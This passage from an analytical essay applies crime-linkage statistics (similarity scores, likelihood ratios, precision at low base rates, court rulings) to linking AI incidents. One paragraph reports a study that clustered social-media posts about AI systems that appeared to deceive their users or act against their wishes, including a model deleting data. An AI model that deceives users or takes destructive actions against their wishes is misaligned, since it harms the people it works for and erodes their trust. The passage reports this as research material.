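2. Give each pair of incidents a similarity score.
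3. Turn the score into the probability that the two share a source.
4. Link the pair if the probability is above a chosen threshold.

### Scoring two invented frauds

Suppose investigators have the full files of two investment frauds in different countries and code both on the same form. The table leaves out features that neither fraud had.

| Feature | Fraud A | Fraud B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrote the messages | Yes | Yes |
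| First contact through a messaging app | Yes | Yes |
| Fake trading website | Yes | Yes |
| Payment in cryptocurrency | Yes | Yes |
| Deepfake video of a celebrity | Yes | No |
| Cloned voice on the phone | Yes | No |
| Promise of guaranteed returns | Yes | No |
| Fake news article | No | Yes |
| Caller claimed to work for a bank | No | Yes |

The frauds share four of the nine features, so Jaccard's coefficient is 4/9, or 0.44.

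A score of 0.44 means little until the analyst knows how unrelated frauds score. It would be above the median even for linked pairs in Slater and colleagues' sample of British sexual offences. But if nearly every investment fraud uses a fake trading website and asks for cryptocurrency, two unrelated frauds could easily score 0.44.

Researchers therefore go back to solved cases and check how often pairs with a given score turned out to be linked. Most use logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to the results:

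ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × score

Here p is the probability that the pair is linked, and b₀ and b₁ are estimated from the solved cases. If b₀ were −6 and b₁ were 8, a score of 0.44 would give −2.48 on the right-hand side, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. Nobody appears to have published a set of solved AI incidents large enough to fit such a curve, and a curve fitted to burglaries would probably be wrong for online fraud.

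### Why rare features should count for more

With this method, every pair that scores 0.44 gets the same 8%, whichever features it shares. Tonkin, Pakkanen and colleagues (2017) object in *Using offender crime scene behavior to link stranger sexual assaults* that this discards information, because completely different behaviours can give two pairs the same score.

Suppose two other frauds also share four features out of nine, but the shared features are more unusual. Both websites give the address of the same demolished hotel and cite the same non-existent regulator, both frauds charge victims a "harbour tax", and both chatbots end their messages with the same line of poetry. Jaccard's coefficient is again 0.44, but most people would find this pair far more suspicious.

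The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a resemblance is if the source is the same than if it is not. Suppose an actor who shows a feature in one fraud repeats it in the next 80% of the time. If half of all actors show that feature, a fraud by someone else has a 50% chance of showing it too, and the ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If only 5% of actors show it, the ratio is 0.8/0.05, or 16. When features are independent, the analyst can multiply their ratios.

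| Share of actors who show each feature | Likelihood ratio for one shared feature | Likelihood ratio for four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 16 | 65,536 |

Pairs with the same Jaccard's coefficient can therefore differ ten-thousandfold in the strength of the evidence. *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage* uses this ratio under the name "Bayes factor". Its numerator reflects how consistent actors are, and its denominator reflects how common the resemblance is between different actors, so a single number covers both principles of crime linkage.

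The analyst multiplies the ratio by the odds of a link before the comparison, then converts the resulting odds to a probability. If one pair in 100 is linked, the starting odds are 1 to 99. A match on four common features raises the probability from 1% to about 6%, and a match on four rare ones raises it to 99.8%. The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all pairs that are linked, which is often far below 1%.

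So far the calculation ignores the five features that appeared in only one of the two frauds, which are evidence against a link. If half of all actors show such a feature, the ratio for a mismatch is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and five mismatches multiply to about 0.01. Including them cuts the ratio for the pair with common features from 6.6 to 0.07, so a link is now less likely than it was before the two frauds were compared. For the pair with rare features, the ratio falls from 65,536 to 671, and the probability of a link from 99.8% to 87%.

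A mismatch counts only if the missing feature was absent, not just unreported. The analyst also needs to know how rare each feature is, which is hard to estimate from a small collection. If one fraud in a sample of 20 shows a feature, the best estimate is 5%, but the true share could plausibly be as high as 25%. If it were 25% for each of four shared features, the ratio would be 105 instead of 65,536. A feature can also look rare only because few people have thought to record it.

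### When features are not independent

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, once the analyst knows whether the source is the same, a match on one feature doesn't make a match on another more likely. Suppose the demolished hotel, the fake regulator, the harbour tax and the poetry all come with a scam kit that 5% of actors use. The four matches should then count as one, as they would for hackers who use the same attack framework. The ratio is 16 instead of 65,536, and the probability of a link is about 14% instead of 99.8%, before counting any mismatches.

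A shared language can have the same effect. Two frauds aimed at Korean speakers may have the same working hours, messaging app and kind of bank account simply because both operate in South Korea.

Methods that multiply ratios in this way are called "naive Bayes". Lima and Karabiyik note that the independence assumption rarely holds, although the results are often good. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, offers the explanation that the probabilities, though usually too close to 0 or 1, tend to put the cases in the right order. An analyst therefore loses little by working down a list from the most to the least similar pair, but could be badly wrong in taking the figure of 99.8% literally.

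*A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage* tested naive Bayes on 946 solved break-ins from Baltimore County in the United States. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the method found 82% of the linked pairs. It did better than logistic regression and about as well as boosted trees, a more complex method that does not assume independence. However, distance and time accounted for about 95% of the influence in the boosted trees. The test is therefore weak evidence that naive Bayes would work on AI incidents, where the analyst often has only behavioural evidence.

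The simplest remedy for double counting is to count features with a common origin as one, but this requires someone to know that the kit exists. Logistic regression with a separate weight for each feature can also reduce it, because it fits all the weights together, but it needs enough solved cases to do so reliably.

### A comparison of three methods

Tonkin and colleagues compared methods that summarise each pair of offences in one or a few scores with methods that weigh every behaviour separately. They used data on 3,364 sexual offences by strangers in Belgium, Finland, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, each coded for 166 yes-or-no behaviours. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs included unsolved series that DNA had linked and offences by people with only one known offence. The offences formed 4,569 linked pairs and about 5.65 million unlinked ones.

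| Method | AUC | Hit rate at a 15% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on one Jaccard's coefficient | 0.87 | 75% |
| Classification trees | 0.88 | 76% |
| Bayesian, counting only behaviours present in both crimes | 0.86 | 72% |
| Bayesian, treating shared presence and shared absence alike | 0.89 | 77% |
| Bayesian, treating shared presence and shared absence as different | 0.91 | 83% |

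The classification trees used five scores for each pair of crimes: control of the victim, escape, personal style, sexual behaviour and choice of target. A tree splits the pairs repeatedly by these scores, so it can link some crimes mainly by how the offender controlled the victim and others mainly by the choice of target. If a tree could not classify a pair, the researchers passed that pair to another tree.

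The Bayesian methods used individual behaviours, estimating how often linked and unlinked pairs matched on each one. Tonkin and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that using individual behaviours may be better than relying on a single summary score. The Bayesian method that counted only behaviours present in both crimes did slightly worse than logistic regression on a single score. The Bayesian approach did better only when it also counted behaviours absent from both crimes.

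That advantage may not carry over to public reports of AI incidents, which rarely establish that something did not happen. An AI company with complete logs could make better use of shared absences.

Tonkin and colleagues caution against reading much into the differences between methods, since even tiny differences are statistically significant in such a large sample. Long series also have a disproportionate influence. The longest, with 32 crimes, supplied 496 linked pairs, more than a tenth of the total. *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage* avoided this problem when fitting its models by giving less weight to each pair from a long series.

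For a first tool for linking AI incidents, the choice between these methods probably matters less than the quality of the records. A single Jaccard's coefficient already gave an AUC of 0.87 in this study, and no method can recover details that nobody recorded.

### How FireEye compared hacking groups

The security company FireEye faced a similar problem in linking attacks by hackers. Until 2018, its top experts compared clusters of attacks entirely by hand, according to Forbes (2020). By early 2019, it was tracking 50 named groups and thousands of clusters it had not yet attributed. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) describes the program FireEye built to suggest which of these groups and clusters belonged together.

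The program starts with a summary of each group, divided into topics such as malware, infrastructure and communication methods. Each topic lists terms, such as the names of malicious programs, and how often analysts have recorded the group using them. The program then gives each term a weight:

weight = (share of the group's entries in that topic) × ln(all groups / groups that use the term)

Suppose there are 1,000 groups. The logarithm is ln(1,000/5), or 5.3, for a malicious program that five groups use, and ln(1,000/900), or 0.1, for deceptive emails that 900 groups use. If each makes up the same share of a group's entries, the malicious program counts about 50 times as much as the emails.

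Next, the program compares two groups on each topic by cosine similarity, which is 1 if their weighted terms occur in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. Because only the proportions matter, a small new cluster can match a group with years of recorded activity. But a cluster with a single recorded program may also get a very high score on very little evidence.

FireEye still had to combine the topics into one score. It first used a simple average, but its analysts felt that malware should matter more than, for example, the location of servers. They could not agree on objective weights, and they had analysed too few pairs of clusters to learn the weights from past decisions. So FireEye's data scientists created thousands of artificial clusters by drawing random samples from the records of well-established groups. Because they knew which samples came from the same group,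 they could use them to fit the weights.

This is an ingenious substitute for ground truth, but it makes the task easier than it is in practice. Two random samples from one group's file draw on the same years and attacks, so they should resemble each other more than two separate campaigns would. The files also contain only activity analysts had already attributed to the group, perhaps because of the same programs that raise the method's similarity scores.

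Berninger reports that the program had informed, discovered or justified dozens of merges since FireEye began using it in December 2018, but gives no error rates. Analysts made the final decisions. The program dated each activity by when someone recorded it instead of when it happened, which made changes over time hard to follow.

Giving rare features more weight helps only if groups have some. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) looked for behaviours specific to a single hacking group. Even after they combined two sources and added details from threat reports, 64% of groups had none, so an analyst should not expect most groups to have a signature. Linking incidents to those groups may still be possible, because several fairly uncommon behaviours can add up to strong evidence if they are independent.

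### Matching reports of the same AI incident

The system that Russo and colleagues built for the AI Incident Database has the most accurate published results on AI incidents. Their 3,805 reports covered 815 incidents, and they set aside 475 of the reports for testing.

The system turns the title and text of each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the title and description of each incident. It then ranks the incidents by cosine similarity to the report. Two texts can have similar embeddings even if they use different words.

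| System | Right incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% |
| Keyword search with automatically generated queries | 70.4% |
| Best text embeddings, titles only | 77.2% |
| Best text embeddings, titles and full text | 98.2% |

Report length made little difference. The system placed the right incident in the top three for 98.9% of the shorter reports and 97.3% of the longer ones. Russo and colleagues also trained the system on growing numbers of reports, adding the oldest first. Accuracy rose from 92.1% with 571 reports to 95.3% with 2,855, though it dipped to 88.3% in between.

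Because the system looks for reports of the same event, the 98.2% figure does not measure how well it would link actors or causes.

The study also didn't test reports of new incidents. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so a correct match always existed. The system returns a ranked list even for a new incident, and the study doesn't measure how well an editor could tell from the scores that every suggestion is wrong. The test may also have been easier than real use. Editors write an incident's description from the reports they have, so in some cases the system was probably matching a report to a summary of that same report.

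The database has had its own matching tool since 2022, which Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson (2022) describe in *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*. It averages the embeddings of all the reports on an incident and compares a new report with each average. When they tested it by removing reports one at a time, it matched them to the right incident about 94% of the time. This test didn't cover new events either. Editors use the tool to notice when a submission is already in the database. It works less well on short texts, and Broce and colleagues suspected that it favours incidents with many reports.

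Another tool for the database looks for similar uses instead of repeated reports. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, describe how the governance company Trustible uses a language model to summarise what the AI system in each incident was meant to do, then compares these summaries with descriptions of how other organisations use AI. A company that deploys a coding assistant can find past incidents involving a different assistant that did the same job. Such a match can warn the company of a risk, but it is not evidence that the two assistants share a fault.

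Zhang, Ye and colleagues' *RiskNet* (2026) tested a model on 244,489 pairs of reports, including difficult pairs that looked alike but described different incidents. The model found 82% of the matching pairs, but only about half of the pairs it linked were correct. It isn't necessarily worse than Russo and colleagues' system, because it had to reject false matches, whereas theirs only had to rank a true match near the top.

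When the researchers chained matching pairs together in an early experiment, more than 260,000 reports ended up in a single cluster. They therefore added a report to a cluster only if it matched every report already there. On test data with 351 incidents, this rule produced 476 clusters, so it split incidents more often than it merged separate ones. On the full collection, it sorted 264,776 reports into 54,386 clusters.

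*Scheming in the wild* (2026) combines text similarity with coded features. The researchers collected posts on X about AI systems that appeared to deceive their users or act against their wishes. They grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the groups fell within 60 days of each other and their texts were similar enough. They then checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. The procedure reduced 895 reports to 698 incidents, but the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some duplicates and merged some separate incidents. Reports from two users who lost data to the same product in the same month could easily be merged into one incident.

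### How probable should a link be before someone acts on it?

The right threshold depends on what happens if the link is wrong and what happens if the investigator misses it. Let C_F be the cost of a false link and C_M the cost of a missed one. If the probability of a link is p, making the link has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, because it is wrong with probability 1 − p. Not making it has an expected cost of p × C_M. Linking is the cheaper choice when

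p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

This is a special case of Elkan's rule for any yes-or-no decision, and it assumes that correct decisions cause no loss. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Acting on a link that is probably false can be sensible, just as a bank may block a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The table applies the rule to three decisions. The costs are invented, and the last column assumes that one pair in 100 is linked.

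| Decision | Cost of a false link : cost of a missed link | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | 1 : 20 | 5% | 5 |
| Ban the linked accounts | 4 : 1 | 80% | 396 |
| Name a culprit in public | 99 : 1 | 99% | 9,801 |

The four common features in the first pair of frauds have a ratio of 6.6, just enough to justify an inquiry if the analyst doesn't know whether the other features are absent. If they are, the ratio falls to 0.07 and the inquiry is not worth opening. The pair with rare features has a ratio of 671 after counting its mismatches, which would justify a ban but not a public accusation.

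The threshold for opening an inquiry can be low because a false lead mainly wastes an analyst's time. More leads still take more time, so a team with only enough staff for 20 inquiries should start with the 20 most probable links. This requires only a reliable ranking, and Elkan's point about naive Bayes suggests that the ranking may be reliable even when the probabilities are exaggerated.

The threshold for a ban should vary with the suspected misuse. If missing a link could allow serious violence, a missed link might be ten times as harmful as a false one, and the threshold would fall to 9%. For minor spam, it could reasonably be above 80%. The company should also count the harm a wrongful ban does to the customer, who may be the victim of a stolen key or may only have used the same reseller as the offender. A temporary suspension with a quick appeal does less harm than a permanent ban,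 so it can have a lower threshold.

Naming a culprit requires the highest threshold, because a public accusation is difficult to undo and may lead other investigators to stop looking. Exaggerated probabilities are also most harmful here. A calculation that ignored the shared scam kit would put the probability of a link at 99.8%, when the correct figure was 14%.

Investigators can check such figures against solved cases, but they would need many of them. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), for example, merges aviation accident records from several countries. A first check of 40 automatic merges found no mistakes, but the error rate could still have been as high as about 7.5%. A second check, aimed at kinds of merge that the first had missed, found four mistakes in 30. Showing that fewer than 1% of links are wrong would take about 300 randomly chosen links with no mistakes. Until someone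 has done this for AI incidents, behavioural similarity alone is too weak a basis for naming anyone.

Investigators can treat a link as tentative instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. The aviation project merges records with high scores automatically and holds less certain ones for a person to review. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* page describes three labels for links between hacking activity and known groups: "confirmed" for full confidence, "suspected" for high or moderate confidence, and "possible" for low confidence. A security team could investigate a possible link without treating it as established.

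Analysts can also wait too long for certainty. Collier and Ronis (2023) warn in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* that if analysts set the bar for merging clusters too high, their clients can't respond to threats in time. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which the name "Winnti" lost much of its meaning after different security organisations applied it to loosely related activity. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which attackers reached many organisations through one software supplier, Mandiant published what it knew about the attackers under the temporary label UNC2452. Defenders could use the technical details during the many months before Mandiant merged that cluster with the Russian group APT29.

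## How many links would be wrong

Even when actors are consistent and distinctive and the records are good, some links inferred from resemblances will be wrong. The number of wrong links depends on the method's accuracy and on how rare linked pairs are. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on sexual offences.

Woodhams and colleagues used the same 3,364 offences from five countries that Tonkin and colleagues used to compare methods. These were 2,081 solved crimes from series, 1,191 solved crimes by people with only one known offence, and 92 unsolved crimes that DNA had linked into series. A program compared every offence with every other offence from the same country, which gave 4,569 linked pairs and 3,401,679 unlinked ones.

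The median Jaccard's coefficient was 0.44 for linked pairs and 0.24 for unlinked pairs. The AUC was 0.85, which is good by the usual standards. The researchers then asked practitioners what false alarm rate to assume, settled on 15%, and counted the decisions the method would make.

| | Method links the pair | Method leaves it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Same offender | 3,247 | 1,322 |
| Different offenders | 532,170 | 2,869,509 |

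The method found 71% of the truly linked pairs, but only 3,247 of the 535,417 links it made were correct, about one in 165.

The method was still much better than chance. Picking two offences from the same country at random would have found a linked pair about once in 745 tries. However, some pairs of offences by different people matched on every recorded behaviour, and some pairs by the same person matched on none. With 3.4 million unlinked pairs, even a modest share of misleading matches produces many false links.

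### Calculating precision

Precision is the share of a method's links that are correct. Let b be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate. Out of all the pairs compared, a share hb are linked pairs that the method links, and a share f(1 − b) are unlinked pairs that it links by mistake. So

precision = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

In Woodhams and colleagues' data, b is 0.134% and h is 71%. The false alarm rate was nominally 15%, but the counts give 15.6%. With these values, the formula gives the same 0.6%.

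When linked pairs are this rare, precision is roughly b × h/f. Raising the hit rate from 71% to 100% would multiply precision by only 1.4, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would multiply it by nearly ten. Making individual links trustworthy therefore depends mainly on reducing false alarms.

### A database of 1,500 incidents

Suppose a database holds 1,500 AI incidents, similar in size to the AI Incident Database. It contains 100 series of four incidents each, and the other 1,100 incidents are unrelated to any other. Each series contains six pairs, so there are 600 linked pairs. The database has 1,500 × 1,499 / 2, or 1,124,250, pairs in total, so only about one pair in 1,874 is linked.

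A method with a 71% hit rate would find 426 of the linked pairs. The table shows how many false links it would also produce.

| False alarm rate | False links | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 168,548 | 0.25% |
| 5% | 56,183 | 0.75% |
| 1% | 11,237 | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,124 | 27% |
| 0.04% | 449 | 49% |
| 0.004% | 45 | 90% |

The false alarm rate has to fall to about 0.04%, nearly 400 times lower than the rate in the study, for half the links to be right. The table is also optimistic, because it keeps the hit rate at 71% throughout. A method that became stricter without getting better at distinguishing linked pairs from unlinked ones would also miss more true links.

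A larger database makes the problem worse. With 3,000 incidents and 200 series of four, linked pairs double but total pairs quadruple, so the base rate halves and precision roughly halves too.

Because of this base rate, the same evidence should leave an analyst less confident that a given pair is linked than it would for the invented frauds. The probabilities for those frauds were calculated as if one pair in 100 was linked, but in this database only about one in 1,874 is.

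| What the two frauds share | Likelihood ratio | Probability if 1 pair in 100 is linked | Probability in this database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four common features | 6.6 | 6% | 0.35% |
| Four rare features that come from one scam kit | 16 | 14% | 0.85% |
| Four independent rare features, with five mismatches | 671 | 87% | 26% |
| Four independent rare features, mismatches unknown | 65,536 | 99.8% | 97% |

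Only the last pair still has a high probability after the change, and that probability depends on the four features being as rare and as independent as the analyst believes.

Each action also requires stronger evidence. With the costs assumed earlier, opening an inquiry now takes a likelihood ratio of about 94, banning linked accounts about 7,500, and publicly naming a culprit about 185,000. The pair with a ratio of 671 would still justify an inquiry but no longer a ban.

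### One false link can merge two series

A false link does more damage when analysts combine pairs into groups. Suppose there are two series of four incidents each, and a method finds all six pairs in each series but also makes one false link between them. Twelve of its 13 links are right, a precision of 92%. If the analyst then groups all the incidents connected by links, the two series become one group of eight incidents with 28 pairs. Only 12 of those pairs are right, so precision falls to 43%.

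In the invented database, each series of four incidents can form 5,984 pairs with incidents outside the series. At the false alarm rate that makes half of all links right, each series would have an average of 2.3 false links to outside incidents. If these links fell at random, about nine in ten series would be linked to at least one incident that didn't belong. For nine in ten series to have no such links, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.002%, or about 20 false links in the whole database.

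In practice, false links would be concentrated among the incidents that look most alike, such as cryptocurrency scams with celebrity deepfakes, rather than spread at random. Some series would therefore stay separate, while others would be merged into one large cluster.

Zhang and colleagues' rule requires a new member to match every existing member of a series. Here, the rule would make it harder to merge separate series by mistake, since merging two series of four would take 16 false matches instead of one. But it would also break up real series. If the method finds each linked pair with a probability of 71%, independently of the others, it finds all six pairs in a series of four only 13% of the time.

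### Filters and stricter thresholds

Woodhams and colleagues reply that half a million false links would arise only if someone compared all the crimes in a database at once. Analysts first narrow the search by time, place or what they know about the offender. For example, if DNA has linked the crime to others but the profile matches nobody on the national database, they begin by excluding every case with a known offender.

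Filtering incidents first greatly reduces the number of false links. Suppose an analyst starts with one incident from a series of four in the invented database and compares it with the other 1,499. A method with a 71% hit rate and a 15% false alarm rate would produce about two correct links and 224 false ones. If the analyst could first narrow the search to 50 incidents without losing the other three in the series, the method would produce about two correct links and seven false ones, so nearly a quarter of the links would be right.

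That calculation is optimistic in some ways. The incidents that pass a sensible filter resemble the starting incident more than the rest, so the false alarm rate among them should be higher. If it were 30% instead of 15%, only 13% of the links would be right. A filter can also discard incidents the analyst is looking for, such as a scam that the same ring ran in another country. And the analyst doesn't know at the start whether the incident belongs to a series. In this database, 1,100 of the 1,500 incidents don't belong to one, so any link to them would be false.

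Woodhams and colleagues also expect that police would need a stricter threshold in practice and would accept fewer hits to get it, but they did not calculate how one would perform. A study of Finnish burglaries suggests that a stricter threshold alone may not be enough.

### Why the AUC hides the problem

Ewanation, Bennell and colleagues (2023), in *Receiver operating characteristic curves in the crime linkage context*, tested a linking method on 80 linked and 12,640 unlinked pairs of home burglaries and got an AUC of 0.81. When they capped the false alarm rate at 5%, a third of the rate in the study of sexual offences, the method found 33 of the 80 linked pairs and made 628 false links, so 5% of the links it made were right.

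Precision stayed low at every threshold tested. The most similar pairs of burglaries were often committed by different burglars, so a stricter threshold does not remove them.

An investigator who took an AUC of 0.81 to mean that a link had an 81% chance of being right would overestimate that chance sixteenfold. Ewanation and colleagues found people making this kind of mistake, especially police professionals. Researchers make it too. In a review of studies on forensic risk assessment, which predicts whether people will reoffend, only 34% explained what the AUC meant, and most of those explanations were wrong.

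The percentage of correct decisions is no better a guide. The burglary method classified 95% of the pairs correctly, but one that never linked any pair would have classified 99.4% correctly.

A clue with a higher AUC can also be less useful in practice. In the burglary data, the AUC was 0.76 for how offenders searched a home and 0.72 for how they got in. But when false alarms were limited to 5%, how they got in was the better clue. This can happen because the AUC averages over every possible threshold, including lenient ones that no investigator would use.

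Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. This threshold is best only if linked and unlinked pairs are equally common and all mistakes are equally serious. With more than a thousand unlinked pairs for each linked one, this threshold is far too lenient for links that anyone will act on.

Ewanation and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the counts of right and wrong decisions at several thresholds, along with the precision. They also suggest graphs that plot precision against the hit rate, which, as far as they knew, no linkage study had used. Both proposals are sensible for AI incidents too, especially because a company that publishes only an AUC could make a nearly useless tool look reliable.

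They concede that low precision may not be a serious objection if a program only ranks possible links for an investigator to check. In the burglary study, an investigator would have to check about 20 links to find a real one, which might be acceptable for a series of violent crimes but probably not for bicycle thefts. In the study of sexual offences, it would take 165 checks.

Ranking can also look quite good under a different measure. Ewanation and colleagues describe a study of 248 arsons in which a method assigned 33% of the crimes to the right series, compared with 3% expected by chance. But every arson in this kind of test belongs to one of the series in the data, and an analyst can't assume that about a new incident.

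### Why published accuracy may be too high

All these calculations use the published hit and false alarm rates without adjustment. Results on unsolved cases will probably be worse, for several reasons.

Solved crimes may be unusually easy to link if the offenders' habits led to their arrest. Woodhams and colleagues could check this because their collection included unsolved series linked by DNA. The AUC was 0.86 for solved series and 0.79 for unsolved ones.

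The unsolved sample was small, with 92 crimes and 563 linked pairs, but an earlier study of South African rapes found a similar pattern. Crimes in series that police had first identified through DNA were less alike than crimes in series first identified by the offender's methods. Adding the unsolved crimes to the full collection hardly changed the overall AUC, because they supplied only 12% of the linked pairs. Unsolved crimes may make up a much larger share of a working database.

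DNA does not completely remove the bias either, because it reveals only the series in which the offender left DNA. AI incidents have no equivalent of DNA that could be used to check for the same bias.

Accuracy also varied by country.

| Country | AUC | Linked pairs | Unlinked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.85 | 400 | 29,246 |
| United Kingdom | 0.83 | 2,537 | 3,321,794 |
| South Africa | 0.79 | 1,388 | 28,502 |
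| Netherlands | 0.76 | 189 | 14,689 |
| Finland | 0.56 | 55 | 7,448 |

Woodhams and colleagues could not explain the variation. The countries may have contributed different proportions of solved and unsolved crimes, offenders may differ in which behaviours set them apart, or the series studied may have happened to be easy or hard to link. The Finnish records were also much thinner. Whatever the reason, a method that works in one country may fail in another, so a method tested on one company's records may also fail on another's.

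The combined AUC of 0.85 matches the best of the five countries and exceeds the other four. Pooling the data may explain this. South Africa supplied 30% of the linked pairs, and the United Kingdom supplied 98% of the unlinked ones, so many of the comparisons behind the combined figure are between a linked South African pair and an unlinked British pair. If two South African files generally share more recorded behaviours than two British files, the combined AUC rises even if the method is no better at separating offenders within South Africa, which is what an analyst there needs.

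Easy comparisons also raise the AUC. It rose from 0.86 to 0.91 when the researchers added unlinked pairs of crimes from different countries, which they had left out of their main results. Tonkin and colleagues' 5.65 million unlinked pairs cover every possible combination in the same collection, including crimes from different countries, so their AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91 may be somewhat inflated.

AI incident databases would offer many more easy comparisons, because they include incidents as different as car crashes, wrongful arrests and deepfake scams. Suppose a test contains a million unlinked pairs. In 900,000 of them, the two incidents are so different that the method never links them. In the other 100,000, the incidents are of the same kind, and the method wrongly links 15% of the pairs. The overall false alarm rate is only 1.5%, but the analyst still has 15,000 false links to deal with.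 A fair test would compare only incidents of the same kind, such as scams with other scams.

### What courts have made of linkage evidence

Courts have disagreed about whether an expert may tell a jury that one person committed several crimes. According to Woodhams and colleagues, courts in South Africa, Canada and several American states have admitted linkage evidence, in cases that included burglary, robbery, rape and murder. Courts in Scotland and New Jersey have refused it.

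In *Pennell v. State* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court approved the testimony of John Douglas, who led the FBI's behavioural science unit. Douglas had reviewed the deaths of three women and concluded that the same person had killed them all. The defence argued that the testimony had to meet the legal test for scientific evidence. The court disagreed, because Douglas was giving an opinion based on knowledge and experience instead of reporting the result of a scientific test. Specialised experience that could help the jury was enough.

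The court allowed Douglas to discuss the "signature" aspects of the killings but not to compare the defendant with a general profile of serial murderers. The jury convicted the defendant of two murders and could not agree on the third, although Douglas had attributed all three to one killer. DNA and carpet fibres also tied the defendant to one of the victims. The convictions therefore show little about whether Douglas's method works.

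The New Jersey Supreme Court took a stricter view in *State of New Jersey v. Steven R. Fortin* (2000). Prosecutors wanted a retired FBI agent, Robert Hazelwood, to compare a murder in New Jersey with an assault in Maine. Fortin had already pleaded guilty to the assault, so an opinion that one person had committed both crimes was in effect an opinion that Fortin was guilty of the murder.

Hazelwood listed 15 similarities in how the attacker had operated and five in what he called ritual behaviour. He had never seen either combination in any other crime, so he thought it highly improbable that two different people were responsible.

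The court held that linkage analysis was not reliable enough to show that the same person had committed both crimes. Only Hazelwood and a few close associates practised it, so there were no independent peers to test the theories and no way to reproduce the results. The court would still let Hazelwood describe the similarities, as an experienced investigator of such crimes, but not say whether they pointed to one attacker. It also doubted that some of the similarities were unusual, since many attackers choose women who are alone and many attack at night.

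Hazelwood's claim about rarity needs the same caution. Twenty independent features, each found in half of all crimes, would occur together in only about one crime in a million. An investigator who had reviewed 4,000 cases would almost certainly never have seen that combination, even though each feature is common. Some of the features in this case were found in far fewer than half of crimes. But an expert who picks the features after seeing what two crimes have in common can easily find a unique combination. The defence also counted 16 differences between the crimes.

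The New Jersey Supreme Court suggested a better approach, in which the expert would draw on a reliable database of cases so that others could test the claim that a combination was rare. In effect, the court was asking for evidence about the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

In 2013, Scotland's High Court of Justiciary ruled in an appeal against a murder conviction that linkage evidence was inadmissible "in its present state of development", as Counsel's *Young v HM Advocate* reports. COPFS's *Serious and complex case guidance* (2024), which Scottish prosecutors use, quotes the court's reasons. Expert evidence must be relevant to the issue and come from a recognised academic discipline. Its theories must have been tested in research and in practice, its method must be open to challenge, and a jury must be able to weigh its result with the other evidence.

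Nicolson and Wheate (2020), in *The Young Grandfather*, call this a five-stage test of "sufficient reliability". The court did not say where the criteria came from. Maher (2014), in *9th Programme of Law Reform*, thought they were probably based on a report by the Law Commission for England and Wales or on *Daubert*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision. Under *Daubert*, judges consider whether a method has a known or potential error rate.

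New Jersey has since adopted some of the *Daubert* approach, and its Supreme Court has ordered a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*. It did so even though courts had accepted fingerprint evidence for a century. Linkage by behaviour has a much shorter record and a far weaker basis, so courts are unlikely to treat it more leniently.

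The New Jersey and Scottish courts have the stronger argument. An expert who relies on experience can be wrong as often as one who relies on statistics, and presenting the opinion as experience only makes the errors harder to count. Woodhams and colleagues hoped their study would supply some of the figures courts had asked for, but they acknowledge that it tested the principles behind linkage and did not measure how often working analysts are wrong.

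New Jersey's compromise would suit public reports about AI misuse. An AI company could describe what two operations had in common and how often it saw those features elsewhere, without claiming that one actor was behind both.

### What to expect for AI incidents

The measurements closest to this problem come from crimes, online fraud and duplicate reports.

| What the method linked | Study | False alarm rate | Share of links that were right |
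|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual offences by the same person | Woodhams and colleagues | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Burglaries by the same person | Ewanation and colleagues | 5% | 5% |
| Fraud cases with similar email addresses | Bollé and Casey | 3.6% | 7% |
| Reports of the same AI incident | Zhang and colleagues | – | About 50% |

Only the first two rows concern common actors, and neither involves AI. Bollé and Casey's 7% is the share of flagged addresses that really were similar, and similar addresses don't prove a common fraudster. Zhang and colleagues' figure comes from a test set with its own mix of easy and difficult pairs, so precision on a full database could be quite different.

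Everything beyond these figures is inference, though some of it is fairly secure. If a program about as accurate as the methods tested on crimes compares every pair of incidents in a large database, nearly all its links to common actors will be wrong. This conclusion does not depend much on the invented numbers. Suppose one very active ring was behind 50 of the 1,100 unconnected incidents in the example. That would add 1,225 linked pairs and triple the base rate, but with a hit rate of 71% and a false alarm rate of 15%, precision would rise only from 0.25% to about 0.8%.

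It is harder to predict how accurate a method would be on AI incidents. Accuracy may well be lower than for crimes, because public reports usually lack locations and many other details, and unrelated actors increasingly use the same tools. The AUC of 0.56 from Finland's thin records shows how poorly a method can do with too little information. An AI company with complete logs might do considerably better, particularly if it finds the same private code or unusual project in two incidents. A few independent matches of this kind could make a link probable even at a base rate of one in 1,874.

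Until someone measures the error rates, the most defensible use of linkage is to start from one incident, compare it with others of the same kind, and treat the closest matches as leads. Based on the example of 50 incidents, perhaps one lead in ten or one in four would be right, but those figures are guesses about a favourable case.

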